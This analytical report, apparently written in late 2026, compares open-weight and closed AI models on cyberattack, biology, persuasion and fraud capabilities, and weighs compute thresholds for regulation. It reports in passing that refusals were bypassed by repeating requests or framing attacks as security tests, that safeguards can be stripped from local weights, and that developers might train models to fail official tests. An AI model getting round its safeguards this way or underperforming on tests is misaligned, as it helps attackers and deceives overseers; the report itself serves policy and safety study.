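| One narrow task | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | Opus 4.6: $15.17 |
| One narrow task | V4-Pro: $0.28 | Opus 4.5: $12.50 |
| One run on a simulated network | GLM-5.2: $46 | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 |
| One run on a simulated network | V4-Pro: $1.19 | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 |

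The task prices cover only tasks that both models in a table row solved every time, so V4-Pro's forty-fivefold price advantage applies to work it could do reliably. $85 would pay for about 70 V4-Pro runs on the simulated network, but the model would probably stall at about the same point each time.

Safeguards hardly hindered the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times. The American testing body CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help an agent develop attacks on software and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models. GLM-5.2 may resist attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open-weight models, but anyone running a model on their own machines can remove that resistance.

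AISI's lag figures measure how quickly open-weight models caught up with the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026, and their gains in hacking ability were some of the largest jumps that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its figures don't predict when open-weight models will match those gains.

### After the April jump

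Later results suggest that this jump is taking longer to match. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares models on a version of Epoch's index built from security tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). That put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, from March) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April), and below Mythos Preview (165, also from April). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, but if they are right, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview after six months.

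Epoch's estimate of six to seven months and AISI's of four to seven use different end points. Epoch counted up to October, while AISI counted from one model's release to another's. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by 21 August, when Cloutier and colleagues were discussing it, so by AISI's method GLM-5.3 was at most five and a half months behind GPT-5.4.

The gap was widest on the hardest work. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, partly on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The model starts with a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, in stages from crashing the program to running any code it likes on the victim's machine. The Decoder gives the leading American models' overall score, and the joint assessment gives most of the other results:

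| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to the final stage | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model a month earlier, but it never reached the stage that matters most to an attacker. Until an open-weight model reaches that stage, nobody can express the gap to the frontier there as a time lag.

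K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of its ten runs, which its average score does not show. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven. If runs are independent, an attacker with a 70 per cent success rate needs two runs for a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, while one with a 10 per cent rate needs 22. For someone with cheap computing and plenty of targets, the extra runs may be only an inconvenience. However, ten runs are too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anything from under 1 per cent to over 40. The simulation also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas in a real network each failed run might alert someone.

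The assessment was preliminary, and the institutes could run only some of their usual tests on K3 because of how it was hosted. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, while K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal may therefore get more help from K3, the weaker model, so the gap in full ability overstates how far criminals are from dangerous help.

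### Why the estimates disagree

Across 17 tests of different abilities, open-weight models in 2026 were roughly four to six months behind the frontier on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. The likely reason is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests, or fail to remove the questions from their training data. Epoch gives the first explanation for why its own estimate of four months may be too short. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

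Some of the difference may come from the testing. People who run private tests don't want a developer to see their questions, so they often use copies of an open-weight model hosted by another company. A small hosting error can lower the score without anyone noticing, which makes the lag look longer. AISI also used outside hosts and made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Private tests can also favour a closed model if its developer has had access to the questions.

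The gap probably widens again on practical work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. According to Mantell and Stewart, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, which were the ones closed models handled best. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

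Leading companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, as Epoch and Raschka note. If a company finishes a model in June and releases it in September, measuring the lag from September understates its lead by three months. An overseer allowed to test models inside the company before release would get those months as extra warning.

Planners can reasonably expect an open-weight model to match a closed model's scores on familiar public tests in three to four months. For most skills that carry over to practical work, six months or more is a safer estimate. Open-weight models could catch up sooner on a particular dangerous skill if a developer concentrated on it.

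### Models that fit on one graphics card

Most of these lags are for very large models. Kimi K3's parameters alone would fill the memory of about 44 top gaming graphics cards, which have 32 gigabytes each. Models small enough to fit on one such card take longer to reach the same level, but far more people can run them privately.

Epoch AI measured this lag in August 2025 for the Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It first worked out how large a model would fit. At 4 bits per parameter, with room for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, the limit was about 40 billion parameters. It then compared the progress of the best models below that size with progress at the frontier:

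| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences between answers) | 12.4 months |

The longest lag is on the one measure that relies on people comparing answers, which supports Epoch's warning that developers of small models may be optimising for particular tests. The size limit is also generous for long tasks, because the card has to store the conversation as well as the model. Epoch notes that a reasoning model producing 20,000 tokens would need about 15 gibibytes for the conversation, instead of 6.6. By Epoch's formula, that cuts the limit to about 25 billion parameters.

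Small models have kept improving since. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open-weight model that would run on Apple's most expensive laptop, whose maximum memory stayed at 128 gigabytes. The best score on Artificial Analysis's main index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. Qwen3.6 27B, which scored 46, takes up only 15 gigabytes when compressed, so it fits on a single gaming graphics card. Doubling an index score does not mean doubling intelligence, though the article describes the trend as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months. Artificial Analysis also tested the full models, and compression typically lowers the score by a point or more. Even so, a model that fits on one graphics card now outscores the best model that a top laptop could run half a year earlier.

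Models with close scores can differ greatly in reliability. Ellis, in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, cites a standard programming test on which Qwen3.6 27B scored 77.2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6. The small model failed 22.8 per cent of the tasks, twice the large model's 11.4 per cent, though some enthusiasts describe it as about 12 per cent behind. On a job that needs many correct steps in a row, those extra failures add up quickly.

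*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as good as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Since GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks, that level of hacking skill would have taken nearly two years to get from a closed model to a gaming card. This is one practitioner's guess, and the lag is much longer than Epoch's 6 to 12 months for general tests. Whichever figure is more accurate, a model that small will probably be below the EU's compute threshold when it arrives.

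### What could lengthen the lag

Access to chips is the most obvious constraint on open-weight models. Chinese companies make most of the leading ones, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy. Some had got round these limits by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

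The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

Slower releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose Moonshot were the only open-weight developer and each of its models came out three months behind. With six months between releases, the average lag would be six months (3 + 6/2). With a year between them, it would be nine. In practice, other developers would fill some of the gap. The rule doesn't restrict American companies, so even if Chinese developers fell far behind, the best new open-weight model would still be only about six months behind at release, judging by Amazon's Ergo.

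New methods at the frontier could lengthen the lag for a while, as they did at the start of each era that Cloutier and colleagues describe. The leading companies could also lengthen it by keeping more of their best models in-house, where rivals can't distil them. The measured lag would then shrink even as the real lag grew, because Raschka and Epoch compare open-weight models with closed models whose scores are public.

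A shortage of chips could make the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP more likely to miss capable models. Moonshot kept up in 2026 partly by training K3 on far more compute than K2, which very probably put K3 over the threshold. A developer with fewer chips may have to return to smaller training runs. Its models would then reach a given capability later, but would be more likely to do so below the threshold.

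## What cheap and open-weight models can do to cause harm

A model six months behind the frontier can be above the danger threshold for one kind of harm and far below it for another. The evidence is best for cyberattacks, because researchers can stage them on isolated computers and victims report them. It is much more limited for biological weapons, because nobody can safely run the decisive experiment.

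### Attacks on software

Much of the recent evidence concerns GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai announced in August 2026. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.0 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Kimi K3 had scored 32 per cent in the July government tests.

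Z.ai said it would use the delay to strengthen the model's safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques still bypassed the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts and failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but an outside group had a similar experience.

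*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the "patch gap", the time between a software maker publishing a security fix and users receiving it. The model built a working attack on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information available when each version came out. Users could have lost files and saved passwords just by opening the attacker's web page. The researchers allowed 48 hours per version, and the fastest attempt took 12. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers presented the work to the model as a security exercise, and no safeguard interrupted it.

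The $1,000 figure excludes startup costs. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, so at least $94,000 went to preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting from scratch might also need far more than $1,000 for the first success, though each later one would be cheap.

The six successes are also not independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all relied on the same second flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, didn't yet know about. Epoch AI reported the flaw and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

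Epoch AI spent about $100,000 trying to attack Google's Chrome with GLM-5.3, without success. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. SANS, a security training organisation, cites an April 2026 experiment in which a mid-tier open-weight model, working inside a purpose-built system, found ten previously unknown flaws in Chrome. Finding a flaw is easier than building a complete attack, but the result suggests that the software around a model can partly make up for its weakness.

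Lambert objects that a working exploit is only one step in an attack, because a hacker must still get people to visit the malicious page. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* agrees that finding targets and avoiding detection take time and money, but argues that a shortage of expertise used to limit exploit building more than any other step. If so, GLM-5.3 has removed much of what kept less skilled criminals from attacking ordinary computer users. The test doesn't show that GLM-5.3 could shut down a power grid. It also doesn't settle whether a model trained below the EU's compute threshold can become this dangerous, because GLM-5.3's training compute is unknown.

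### The attacks of autumn 2026

Real attacks rose soon after GLM-5.3's release, although officials were slow to notice. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. As of 3 November, experts had still seen no matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

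This may be partly because the earlier statements were about newly discovered flaws, while the attacks used old ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses were new, that the attackers' tools gave them no ability a typical hacker would have lacked, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The speed, cost and persistence of the attacks had changed, however.

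Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is a rise from fewer than seven a day to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator doesn't count those separately.

Several of the attacks involved Artex, a free program released in August that lets almost any language model carry out most stages of a break-in. The FBI's November alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), linked Artex to the theft of personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described Artex as part of a broader shift to automated attacks, including attacks on governments and police. The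 American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks, but the FBI named no victims or culprits (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

No agency has said what share of these attacks used open-weight models. The NCSC blames "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" without separating the two. These resellers sell unauthorised access to models that run on a company's servers. The FBI comes closest to a breakdown. It analysed copies of Artex run by attackers and found that Chinese models were the most common and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*. The FBI attributed this to the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to the absence of visible guardrails when an attacker described the work as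 a security test.

This is good evidence that cheap models from an open-weight developer carry out much of the work in Artex attacks, but weaker evidence that the attacks depended on the weights being public. DeepSeek also sells access to its models on its own servers, and it could have refused requests from attackers who used that service or closed their accounts.

Other attackers steal access to AI models. Amazon found groups using Artex to steal the digital keys that customers use to pay for models, then using those keys to pay for finding more keys. The security company Rapid7 lists stolen accounts and hijacked keys alongside open-weight models in the criminal market, and warns that some of the services on sale are ordinary public models at inflated prices. Counts of misuse by the leading AI companies can't show what share involves open-weight models either. As the law firm Mishcon de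 Reya points out, Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, so criminals who use open-weight ones don't appear in its data.

The attackers' preference for Flash, DeepSeek's cheaper line, fits the idea of overshoot, since they had stronger models available and chose one that was good enough. But the harm so far is mostly theft of data and money, well below what frontier laws define as catastrophic. The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October did exceed California's $1 billion threshold. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record, and Binance, after its own investigation, described months of preparation, sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, so the theft is poor evidence about open-weight models.

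### Acceleration or step change

Before the attacks became widely known, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos in April. He expected that the release would have increased cyberattacks by speeding up existing trends, without causing a sudden jump in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had since crossed the same capability threshold, and little seemed to have happened more than a month after its release.

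Lambert was answering strong warnings. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, a forecast Lambert considers more reasonable.

One weakness in his argument is that Anthropic did not publish Mythos in April. It gave the model to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the nearly five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. A quiet September after that head start doesn't show that an open release in April would have been harmless. It is also unclear whether GLM-5.3 is a fair stand-in for Mythos. Fasano and colleagues agree with Lambert that models with comparable abilities have arrived, but Barry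 put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier, at a level just below Mythos Preview.

By 30 October Lambert still largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry maintains software, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted instability but not collapse. In an earlier post, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he had conceded that an open-weight Mythos was a harder case than previous scares.

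Lambert also argues that open-weight models help defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* agrees, though the company hosts open-weight models and so has an interest in the answer. Z.ai does list 2,436 vulnerabilities it identified in 269 open-source projects. But the NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, because autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on.

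The forecasts are hard to score because only one included a date. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, predicted that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months, after which every ransomware gang would be able to exploit unknown flaws cheaply. The table lists a reasonable test for each forecast.

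| Forecast | What would count as failure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stamos: open-weight models catch up in six months and arm every ransomware gang | Gangs still depend on old, known weaknesses long after the models catch up | Timing roughly right, but the NCSC still sees only old weaknesses |
| Wiblin: disaster if criminals get Mythos | Criminals have an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview for six months and no essential service suffers a long shutdown | Too early to judge |
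| Lambert: acceleration, no step change | Attackers using open-weight models shut down essential services, or unknown flaws become a routine tool of ordinary criminals | Holding, though Japan's figures put it under strain |

The period for the second forecast may have begun on 4 November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. The model appeared stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work in early tests. If outside tests show that it matches Mythos Preview, May 2027 would be a fair time to judge the forecast. The third forecast has no obvious date for judging it, and an eightfold rise in breach reports could be called either an acceleration or a step change. Unless both sides agree on a number in advance, each will probably be able to claim it was right.

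### Biological models

In biology, the models furthest below the general thresholds are specialised ones. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released openly in February 2025, was trained on DNA sequences instead of text. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. The usual formula puts its training compute at 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which supports the common estimate of about 2 × 10^24.

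The biological model Evo 2 used 22 times the compute threshold that President Biden had set for such models, but that threshold no longer applied when Evo 2 came out. Evo 2 used less than a quarter of the EU's threshold and about a forty-fifth of California's. Lowering the EU and California thresholds might not bring Evo 2 under either law, because both laws cover only models with general abilities.

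In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that Evo models had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. These viruses can't infect people, and the work needed an expert laboratory. The result suggests that specialised models can already extend what skilled scientists are able to make, but it gives little evidence about whether they could help a beginner.

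A general chatbot is more likely to help a beginner, but the evidence of such help is mixed. Models seem to have improved beginners' answers to computer-based problems much more than their laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial in mid-2025 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to biological risk. Of those with access to leading language models, 5.2 per cent completed the main sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. The models may have raised success on a typical single task by a factor of 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so they may not have helped at all. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as those without them.

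Both studies mainly concern closed models from 2025. Open-weight models had reached the mid-2025 frontier by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's index of general capability. The laboratory result is therefore mildly reassuring about the open-weight models available that January, but less so about the stronger ones released since.

OpenAI ran a more direct test before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its staff trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its own "high" risk level. OpenAI reported using 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the European Commission's assumed speed, well below the EU threshold.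 The test is a useful precedent for testing models below the threshold, although OpenAI was judging its own product.

Newer open-weight models are more capable. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards on biology, but that doesn't mean its answers are good enough to help someone make a weapon. The published evidence therefore doesn't establish that any open-weight model has reached the danger level for biological weapons, but the most informative human trial is more than a year old. Delay in testing is a bigger problem for biology than for hacking, because biological danger depends more on whether a model has reached a fixed level of ability.

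### Persuasion and fraud

Small models reached a useful level of persuasion some time ago. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. It found that extra training aimed at persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51 per cent, and that such methods mattered more than the model's size. With this training, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Meta trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a fourteenth of the EU threshold.

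The experiment tested people who had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot. A propagandist would first have to get voters into the conversation, and a more persuasive model doesn't help with that. The training that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A propagandist might not mind the inaccuracy, but it could make the campaign easier to discredit.

Puri's simulations showed that small models could produce enough text, speech or images for fraud at low cost, but not whether the output would fool anyone. Reuters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding partly tested this in 2025 by sending phishing e-mails written by chatbots to 108 older volunteers, about 11 per cent of whom clicked. Two of the five e-mails that drew clicks came from Meta's assistant, then built on its Llama models, while DeepSeek's drew none. There were too few clicks to rank the models, but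 the results do show that a scammer doesn't need the best one.

Longer frauds require a model to win someone's trust over days or weeks. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, compared AI agents with human operators in extended conversations. The participants complied with 46 per cent of the agents' requests and 18 per cent of the humans'. The study didn't establish how small a model could do this. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe plausibly predicts that criminals will run such scams with fine-tuned open-weight models and very little supervision.

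Amazon has seen one group of Artex users try to defeat identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges with faked live video. Models far below the compute thresholds are therefore very probably capable enough to be dangerous in ordinary fraud. The total damage depends on how many victims criminals can reach and how well banks and platforms stop the fraud.

### Removing dangerous material from training

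Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so some developers try to keep their models from learning dangerous skills. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still well above its predecessor's 33.

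The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the score still rose by 48 points from one model to the next. It would have risen by 57.5 points without the removal, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the gain. The reduction was probably small because attacking software takes much the same skills as writing and repairing it, and Moonshot did not want to remove those.

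Removal should work better for knowledge that appears in few ordinary documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering material relevant to biological threats out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked much of that knowledge but were not noticeably worse at other things. They also withstood attempts to teach it to them through further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text. That was more than ten times as much as the safeguards that developers usually add after training could withstand.

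That attack costs little, though. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, which costs around $9 at Heim and Koessler's price for computing. For a model as large as Kimi K3, it would cost about $130. Finding suitable text and the skill to use it would be harder than paying for the chips. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering protects best when the knowledge is hard to find elsewhere.

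Evo 2 is a specialised model whose developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. As a result, it performed poorly on them. Black and colleagues (2025) then trained it further on viruses that infect humans. This restored some of its ability to predict which changes help a virus to escape the immune system, including for a virus that was not in the added data. The recovered ability was weak, with a score of about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

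## Where the threshold should sit

Different harms become possible at very different amounts of training compute, so no single compute threshold separates dangerous models from safe ones. A small Llama model could match GPT-4o at political persuasion, while the far larger Kimi K3 failed at the hardest attacks on browsers. Legislators who use compute as a trigger still have to pick a number, and their choice determines how many models officials must check and which dangers they will miss.

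### A lower fixed number

California could lower its threshold from 10^26 FLOP to Europe's 10^25, and Europe could lower its own. Either change would cover more models, most of them harmless. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each level. Kumar and Manning estimated how much compute the world would use for AI and assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go into training models for release. They divided that share among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecast of the total by each date, with the 90 per cent range in brackets.

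| Training compute | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's slightly later *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gave a similar forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80. Both forecasts are over a year old and count only notable models, such as widely used or highly cited ones, so they miss many models well below the frontier. Kumar and Manning's totals also include models offered only in China, and neither European nor American rules would cover these models.

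By median estimates, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover about three times as many models as one of 10^26 at the end of 2026, and about twice as many two years later. In California, the lower threshold would add Kimi K3 and perhaps Amazon's Ergo and DeepSeek V4 Pro, if the law can be applied to their developers. It would still miss DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, and the persuasive Llama model. A threshold low enough to include the Llama model would cover hundreds of others. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, fewer than half of them notable.

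David Sacks objects that even 10^25 FLOP is too low. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that this threshold is about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models, and that rich companies could bear the cost of the rules more easily than small ones. He has a point about cost, because at Heim and Koessler's prices a $2 million duty per model would add more than a quarter to the cost of a final training run of 10^25 FLOP, but only about 3 per cent at 10^26.

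There is also a technical argument for a lower threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, suggests one as a safety buffer because improvements made after training can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. If danger began at 10^26 FLOP, a thirtyfold buffer would put the threshold at 3.3 × 10^24, almost exactly the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. The article nevertheless concluded that a threshold below the frontier was unwarranted at the time, because smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks.

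A lower threshold also means relying on more developers to report accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing rules depend on self-reported figures, with no independent technical check. If a foreign developer has already published its weights, the European Commission can fine the company or restrict its access to the European market, but these penalties matter only if the company wants to do business there. California would have even less leverage, and neither could retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

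### A number that moves

Officials would have a steadier workload if the threshold rose with the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering any model trained with at least a tenth of that compute. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover about 48 new models in 2028 alone.

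However, a rising threshold soon stops covering capabilities that once put a model at the very top. When Grok 4 was the largest known training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold under this rule would have been 5 × 10^25. Suppose the largest run grows fivefold a year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. A new model as capable as Grok 4 can then stay below the threshold after

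t = ln(10) ÷ ln(5 × g)

years. That is about ten months if g is 3, and seven months if g is 10. With a threshold fixed at 10^25, it would take 3.6 years or 1.7 years. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 within seven months on so little compute that neither rule would have covered it.

Dropping such models makes sense if tests on the first ones found nothing dangerous, or if the danger is relative to the frontier and defenders have newer models. It makes much less sense for an absolute danger such as help with pathogens. Kumar and Manning likewise say the choice depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or the amount relative to the frontier.

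The frontier can also be defined by time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. This definition would include the leading open-weight models, which are only months behind, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. But it would exclude a model that can help make a pathogen once the best systems were more than a year ahead of it. It could also miss a specialised model that scores badly on general tests, a problem the paper acknowledges.

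A compute threshold has to fall over time to keep covering the same capability. One proposal is to index it to "effective compute". A threshold of 10^25 FLOP set in 2024 would have fallen by 2026 to 1.1 × 10^24 if g is 3, or to 10^23 if g is 10. There is no agreed way to measure g, so developers could reasonably dispute which threshold applied to them.

Whether the threshold goes up or down, someone has to be able to change it quickly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that Congress could let an agency change a threshold first and take public comments afterwards. California's officials can only advise the Legislature. Changing the threshold would not give any government more power over a foreign developer that has already published its weights. Any penalty would have to come from the developer's home government or from a country where it wants to sell.

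### Two tiers

A legislature can instead set two compute thresholds, with light duties above the lower one and full duties above the higher one. One American proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have required registration and benchmark tests for models in the lower tier, and a safety plan and a permit for those in the higher tier. The EU already has two tiers, but its lower tier requires documentation rather than safety tests.

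Brief safety tests in the lower tier would make the European Commission's power to designate smaller models more useful. At present, someone has to notice a dangerous model before the Commission can designate it. If every developer above 10^23 FLOP had to submit results from a short standard test, officials could use them to decide which models to examine first. A developer might train its model to do badly on the test, but if the model is open-weight, officials could download the weights and run their own tests.

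Official testing also partly solves the problem of foreign developers. The British and American institutes needed no legal power over Moonshot to test Kimi K3. They couldn't make the company act on the results, but they could warn defenders.

Compute thresholds vary widely among proposals for international treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give thresholds. Two would license or monitor training above 10^25 FLOP and prohibit it above 10^27. Another would start at 10^22 and prohibit training above 10^24, which would have ruled out Kimi K2. Under a treaty, a foreign developer's own government would enforce the limits, but it would have to act before the weights were public. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), if developers learned to spread dangerous training runs across smaller groups of chips, governments would have to track those groups, which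 would be harder and more intrusive.

### When a lower threshold is worth its cost

The calculation below is illustrative. The number of models in the first row comes from Kumar and Manning's medians, and the other inputs are invented. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile if

p × r × H > N × c

where N is the number of extra models covered each year, c is the cost per model to developers and officials, and H is the damage from one serious incident. The expected number of such incidents a year from the extra models is p, and r is the share of them that the rules would prevent.

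Suppose full duties cost $2 million per model and prevent half of incidents. Suppose brief tests cost $50,000 per model, lead to full duties for 5 per cent of models, and prevent 30 per cent of incidents. The last two columns give the value of p at which benefits equal costs.

| Change from 10^26 FLOP | Extra models a year | Yearly cost | Break-even p if H is $1 billion | Break-even p if H is $10 billion |
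|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25, full duties | 17 | $34 million | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| 10^23, full duties | 300 | $600 million | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 10^23, brief tests first | 300 | $45 million | 0.15 | 0.015 |

California counts $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. Full duties at 10^25 would pay for themselves if the extra models they cover would otherwise cause one incident of that size every 15 years. For full duties at 10^23 to pay for themselves, the extra models would have to cause more than one a year. Brief tests make the 10^23 threshold far more affordable, even though they prevent fewer incidents than full duties.

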